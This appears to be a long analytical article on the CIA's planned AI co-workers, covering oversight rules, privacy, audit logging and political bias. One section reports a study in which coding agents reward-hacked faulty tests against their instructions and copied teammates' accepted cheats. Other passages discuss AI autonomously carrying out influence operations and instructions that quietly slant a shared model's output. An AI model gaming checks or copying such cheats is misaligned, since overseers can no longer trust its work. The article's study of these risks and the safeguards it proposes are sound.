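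In the first phase, AI would automate repetitive work while people check its output, which is close to what Ellis promised for the next couple of years. It would then become a collaborator that combines many kinds of data and helps officers develop hypotheses. In the final phase, it would be a strategic partner that monitors world events, develops strategies and helps design influence operations. Teams of people and AI would direct themselves and act within their mission "without needing to escalate decisions". Grunspan and colleagues acknowledge that much of this depends on substantial advances in AI.

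They leave oversight, ethics and final decisions to people, but they also write that AI "autonomously detects and exploits opportunities to influence adversarial behavior". The two statements are compatible if officers approve a class of actions in advance and the AI chooses when to carry them out. The key decision is then how to word the approval, because permission to "discourage C from closing the strait" could cover anything from placing a newspaper article to threatening an official with exposure.

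Russo (2026), in *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?*, objects that the proposal mixes analysis with influence. Directive 203 requires analysis to be independent of political considerations and free of advocacy. Russo does not object to AI that improves sourcing, tests assumptions or makes uncertainty clearer, but fears that AI will become the reason for turning intelligence into a means of intervention.

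The CIA has long carried out covert influence operations as well as analysis, but giving both jobs to one team is dangerous. Suppose a team plants articles in C's press arguing that closing the strait would ruin the country's shipping firms, and C then leaves it open. The team has a strong incentive to report a success, even if C never intended to close the strait. An AI co-worker's search may also return the planted articles as evidence of opinion in C. Grunspan and colleagues do not explain how they would prevent this. Separate analysts could judge the results, with access to a list of everything the team planted.

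### Agents that copy one another's cheating

An officer in charge of ten agents can't read everything they do, so she will rely on automatic checks to identify acceptable work. Agents can pass such checks by reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a passing score without doing the task properly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this behavior with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. An agent cheated if it wrote code to satisfy the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

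Agents based on one OpenAI model cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. All of the agents had been instructed not to cheat.

The experiments also tested several controls. An AI reviewer examined each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. Nearly all the cheats were labelled "rejected" in the record, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them there still cheated. Later review also had limited effect. When the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat, the share of agents that copied it fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Rejecting bad work keeps it out of the final product, but other agents that can read it may still learn from it.

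Warnings worked better when they came early. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent still cheated after a warning. Starting with a new agent also helped. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents cheated on a new problem after seeing a cheat accepted, compared with 32 per cent of agents that hadn't seen one. When a new agent took over with only the old one's notes, the rate was 39 per cent.

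Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents that each saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. Models differ too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The supplier's name doesn't guarantee such behaviour, though. Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

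These were all programming tasks, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Intelligence analysis rarely has pass-or-fail tests, but the CIA would create them by automating its checks. Suppose the software accepts any citation that points to a real report. One agent gets an unsupported paragraph through by citing a report on a different subject, and the others see that it passed and do the same. Their officer then receives ten papers with perfect citation scores and nothing to show that some of the citations don't support the text.

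The CIA could reduce the risk by hiding rejected work from other agents, starting new agents for new tasks and crediting agents that report broken checks. It should also test agents in teams, since a model that behaves well alone may not do so in a group. People would still have to decide what the automatic checks accept. A mistake in those checks could affect every paper the agents produce, so writing and testing them should be among the key decisions that Ellis promised to leave to people.

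## Rules, oversight and political pressure

No public rule in force in December 2026 sets how much of an intelligence assessment a person has to write or check, so Ellis's assurance that people will make the key decisions depends mostly on how the CIA chooses to behave. Existing rules deal mainly with testing, records, secrecy and Americans' privacy, and some rest on a presidential memorandum that no longer applies.

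### The memorandum that President Trump replaced

President Biden issued that memorandum, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), on 24 October 2024. A companion framework banned some uses of AI and set minimum safeguards for other risky ones. It barred agencies from sending out intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without clearly warning the reader. If the CIA's first AI-generated report was produced as autonomously as Politico suggested, it would have needed such a warning.

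On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaces NSM-25. It also rescinds "associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. According to a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the old memorandum had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and encouraged them to depend on single suppliers.

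Under the new memorandum's firmest requirement for an AI co-worker, agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can switch off or degrade a model they depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval.

The memorandum is vague about human involvement, as Insurance Journal noted on 1 July 2026 in a report on Ratcliffe's speech at the Amazon summit. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Having an officer look through a sample of last month's AI-written warnings could meet that definition. Agency heads remain accountable for lawful use, but nobody has to approve a draft. Ratcliffe set a higher standard when he told the summit that "only people can decide which is the right way to go", but his statement does not bind his successor.

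The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that NSPM-11 offers only "lip service" to civil liberties and gives agencies little guidance on how to protect them. Nguyen, a former NSA official, argues in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memo's purpose is to manage the government's dependence on AI companies, not to deregulate. That explains why the text is so specific about suppliers. But EPIC is right that a general duty to obey the law is weaker than a list of banned uses.

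The memorandum gave the White House budget office and the committee that sets policy for classified systems 90 days, until 3 September, to issue rules for governing AI on those systems. They do not appear to have published any by early December. A classified annex was also due on 3 September, and more detail may exist in secret.

### The intelligence agencies' own directive

The most detailed public rules are in ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Directive 505, which applies to all the intelligence agencies. It requires them to assess the impact of their AI systems and manage the risks in line with NSM-25 and its framework, which the president has since withdrawn. The rest of the directive has a separate legal basis in the National Security Act and later laws, and presumably still binds the CIA, unless ODNI has revised it since June without saying so.

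| What Directive 505 requires | What that means for an AI co-worker |
|---|---|
| Agencies enter every model in a shared registry | The CIA can't quietly use an unlisted model |
| Agencies audit their AI periodically, and staff can verify the results | The platform has to keep enough records to reconstruct an answer |
| Agencies test for unexpected changes in performance | Testing continues after installation |
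| Staff can review, challenge and reject what AI recommends | An analyst must be able to delete a proposed key judgment |
| Agencies keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable | A sentence in a draft should lead back to a report |
| Agencies set up ways to report misuse, anonymously when appropriate | An analyst can complain about the tool without giving her name |

Staff also remain responsible for any analysis that draws on AI. This is the closest thing to a public rule on human involvement, but it concerns who is accountable for the work. Analysts must be able to reject a draft, though the directive does not require them to read it closely.

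Under another provision of the directive, if a model might reveal secrets it has been exposed to, its output normally has to carry the most restrictive markings of all that material. If a model were trained on even one report from a closely guarded compartment, its summaries of newspaper articles could be off limits to almost everyone at the CIA. The directive allows lower markings when established guidance supports them.

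On political slant, Directive 505 adds nothing. It prohibits unlawful discrimination and leaves bias in analysis to Directive 203.

### What Congress has added

The intelligence part of Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the head of every intelligence agency to track how its AI performs, including purchased models. Agencies must evaluate qualities including efficacy, fairness and lawfulness. Ratcliffe should therefore already have figures on any co-worker in use, although he doesn't have to publish them.

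The agencies' joint chief AI officer also has to set testing standards in proportion to risk. Congress listed translation and object recognition among the common uses to test, but not drafting. Another official has until 18 December 2026 to identify AI systems that several agencies could share. A drafting assistant is an obvious candidate, but sharing one would spread its faults beyond the CIA.

The law deals with slanted models only indirectly. According to the text and notes in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, the new provisions on testing and on publicly available models do not authorise an official to tell a supplier to "alter a model to favor a particular viewpoint". Officials therefore cannot cite those provisions as permission, but this wording does not ban such demands or cover instructions that an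 agency writes for itself.

NSPM-11 is broader, since it forbids agencies from developing or using AI to "embed ideological bias". But it does not define the phrase, and it gives nobody a right to sue. An official who believes analysis leans left could describe an instruction that pushes it to the right as removing bias.

Congress is considering further oversight measures in two bills, neither of which binds the CIA unless enacted. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its fiscal 2027 bill by 14 votes to 3 (Senator Mark Warner's office, *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The bill includes measures on transparency and accountability in the intelligence agencies' use of AI (Senator Mark Kelly's office, *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*). The House committee passed its own version in July.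 It would establish a chief AI officer for the agencies, a post Directive 505 already provides for, and give their joint inspector general new powers (Federal News Network, *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*, 2026).

### Americans' information

Executive Order 12333 of 1981 allows the CIA to collect, keep and share information about Americans only for approved purposes and under procedures that the attorney general has approved. ODNI repeated this principle in its 2024 interim guidance on large AI models, according to DataGuidance's *ODNI discloses Intelligence Community Guidance on Acquisition and Use*. Under Directive 505, the attorney general's procedures override any AI guidance that conflicts with them. An AI co-worker may therefore show an analyst only information that she could lawfully have found without it.

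Searches of intercepted communications are the difficult part. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. The resulting databases also hold messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. An official may search the data for an American's name or telephone number only with good reason to expect that the search will return foreign intelligence, and the agency must record the search term. The 2024 version of the law was due to expire in April 2026, so a renewal may have changed the details.

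These rules assume that a person types a name. Suppose an analyst asks her AI co-worker who in Washington is lobbying against sanctions on country C. She has named nobody, but a search by meaning could return intercepted messages from three American lobbyists, and the software might then search for each of them by name. If the platform records only the analyst's question, an auditor will not see those three searches. The log has to include every search the software runs, and the CIA should block searches for Americans' names until a person has given a reason.

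A model may also undo an existing privacy protection. Intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with a phrase such as "US person 1", and an official who wants the name has to justify the request. An AI co-worker that can read both the report and the newspapers may infer the name without such a request.

Directive 505 left the use of AI on Americans' data to later guidance, which would also have to reconcile audits with privacy. A log that copies every passage retrieved for the model could keep an American's messages past the deadline for deleting them. But if the log stores only the passages' reference numbers, auditors can't see what the model received after the passages are deleted from the database.

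### Who can check, and what they would need

By law, the CIA has to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees fully and currently informed of its activities. The committees also authorise its budget. But they have small staffs and get most of their information from the agency, so they can't find a flaw in an AI co-worker unless someone tells them where to look.

The CIA's inspector general is better placed, with a legal right of access to the agency's records and employees. The director can stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must explain the decision to the committees within seven days.

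ODNI's analytic ombudsman takes complaints about biased or politicised work. The 2025 law requires training for analysts on how to make these complaints, and ODNI now has to give Congress a list of every product that drew one. The law also requires an annual survey on objectivity across the intelligence agencies. Five agencies, not including the CIA, must also run their own survey.

ODNI writes both the analytic standards and the AI rules, so its independence matters. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that ODNI's director, Jay Clayton, also took charge of AI policy at the White House in October 2026. The White House wants agencies to adopt AI quickly, so Clayton may now have less reason to publicise a failure.

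All these people need records that most software doesn't keep by default. If the CIA published the faulty judgment that country C is "very likely" to close the strait, the inspector general would need those records to find out why.

| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions, with the author and date of every change | Someone had told the model to avoid hedged language |
| The analyst's own request | She had asked for the case that C would close the strait |
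| Model version and settings | The error began with last month's update |
| Reports retrieved, and those ranked just below them | The tanker bookings came 21st, and the model received only 20 reports |
| The model's unedited draft | The model wrote "likely" |
| Each human edit, with the editor's name | A supervisor changed "likely" to "very likely" |

The inspector general could not tell these explanations apart with only the published paper and the final draft. The software might not be at fault at all, as in the last row. Meeting Pfaff's call for logs and investigations requires keeping all six records together.

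The log would need little storage. If 5,000 users each asked 40 questions a day, and every answer used 20 passages of about 2,000 characters, the passages would take up roughly 8 gigabytes a day, or 2 terabytes in a working year, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Controlling the log is harder, because an administrator who can change the instructions may also be able to delete the record of the change. The inspector general could hold a copy that the platform's administrators cannot edit.

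### Disputes over bias at the CIA

Trump, Ratcliffe and other senior officials have vowed to root out an alleged left-wing tilt in the intelligence agencies, according to the Politico article that Simple News Channel reposted. Ellis did not explicitly address this in his April speech.

Ratcliffe had already ordered a review of the best-known case, the 2016 assessment of Russian interference in that year's presidential election. The CIA published the review in July 2025. It criticised the rushed schedule and the unusual involvement of agency heads. It also found that the CIA and FBI should not have expressed high confidence that Vladimir Putin aspired to help Trump win, a judgment in which the NSA had only moderate confidence. But the review did not overturn the judgment itself.

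Another dispute in 2025 concerned political pressure on analysts. The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for all the intelligence agencies, concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua. This undercut the administration's legal case for deporting alleged members. An aide to Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, pressed analysts to rework the text so that it couldn't be used against her or the president. In May Gabbard dismissed the council's two leaders. Her office said this was part of ending the politicisation of intelligence, but critics saw the dismissals as politically motivated.

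In February 2026 the CIA withdrew or revised 19 older papers that it considered below its standards of impartiality. Those it released included papers on LGBT activists in the Middle East and contraceptive shortages during the pandemic. Even if every sentence in such a paper is accurate, the choice of subject can reflect a political preference.

These cases don't establish a general lean to the left. The 2025 review examined a single assessment, and 19 papers chosen for their faults are weak evidence about the thousands of others. To measure a lean, reviewers would have to check a random sample of papers for slant in both directions.

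### How a shared tool could expose bias

An AI co-worker would make that kind of study affordable. It could check several thousand old papers to see whether analysts expressed more confidence in conclusions that suited one party when the sources were equally good. People could then review a random sample of its findings without knowing who was president when each paper appeared.

The tool is also easier to test than a person. The CIA can read its standing instructions and repeat an experiment on it a thousand times. For instance, testers could give it the five reports on the strait, then give it the same reports with a note that the president has publicly ruled out a closure. Because the note adds almost nothing about C's plans, a drop in the model's estimate of the chance of a closure would mean its output is being skewed toward the president's position.

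### How the same tool could slant many papers

Whoever controls the standing instructions can affect every paper that uses them. Suppose an administrator adds a line telling the model to disregard a human source's account of military orders unless satellites or intercepts confirm it. The line looks like good tradecraft. In the earlier calculation, the official's claim multiplied the odds of a closure by 4. Without that claim, the odds fall from 0.40 to 0.10 and the probability from 29 to 9 per cent, which changes "unlikely" to "very unlikely". The line doesn't require the same confirmation if C's officials deny any plan to close the strait, so the stricter standard applies only to evidence for a closure.

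Analysts have biases of their own, but these partly cancel out when many people contribute. A bias that comes from a shared tool does not. If *n* analysts make independent errors with a standard deviation of *σ*, and the tool shifts all their estimates by *b*, the typical error of their average is:

error = √(b² + σ² / n)

If 25 analysts' estimates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, their average is typically off by 2 points. If the tool shifts every estimate by 5 points in the same direction, the typical error rises to 5.4 points, and even with 2,500 analysts it would be about 5.

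Comparing forecasts with outcomes would reveal such a shift only slowly. The CIA would need the results of roughly 780 forecasts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point shift. Rerunning stored questions without the suspicious line in the instructions could reveal it in an afternoon, but only if someone had kept the questions, the reports and the old instructions.

### How far instructions move a model

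In a 2025 study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to rate answers from 24 public chatbot models to 30 political questions. Both Democrats and Republicans thought most of the models leaned left. When the researchers gave the models a short instruction to be neutral, people saw less slant. The results give the officials some reason to worry about the tools, if not the analysts. But the questions concerned American politics, and an answer can seem slanted to a reader and still be accurate.

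In May 2025 an unauthorised change to the standing instructions of Grok, the AI company xAI's chatbot, showed how quickly an instruction can spread. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Users noticed within hours because the replies were so strange. They would have been much less likely to notice if Grok had become slightly more sceptical of one kind of source.

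People can also absorb a model's political bias. In experiments by Jillian Fisher and colleagues, published in 2025, Democrats and Republicans who discussed political questions with a biased model tended to move towards its position, even when that position conflicted with their own party's. CIA analysts have training and colleagues to help them resist this influence, but no public test has measured how well they do so.

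None of this research measured how far an instruction can shift a probability in an intelligence assessment. The CIA could test this by giving a model the same questions and reports with different instructions, and could require this test before anyone changes the instructions on a live platform.

The CIA could also let every analyst read the co-workers' standing instructions. A July 2025 executive order on "woke AI" lets companies that sell language models to the government show openness by disclosing these instructions, but it allows exceptions for national security systems. The Venezuela dispute became public because officials had to ask people to change the text. Officials might need only one cooperative administrator to change an AI co-worker's instructions, and analysts who can't see the change have no chance to object.
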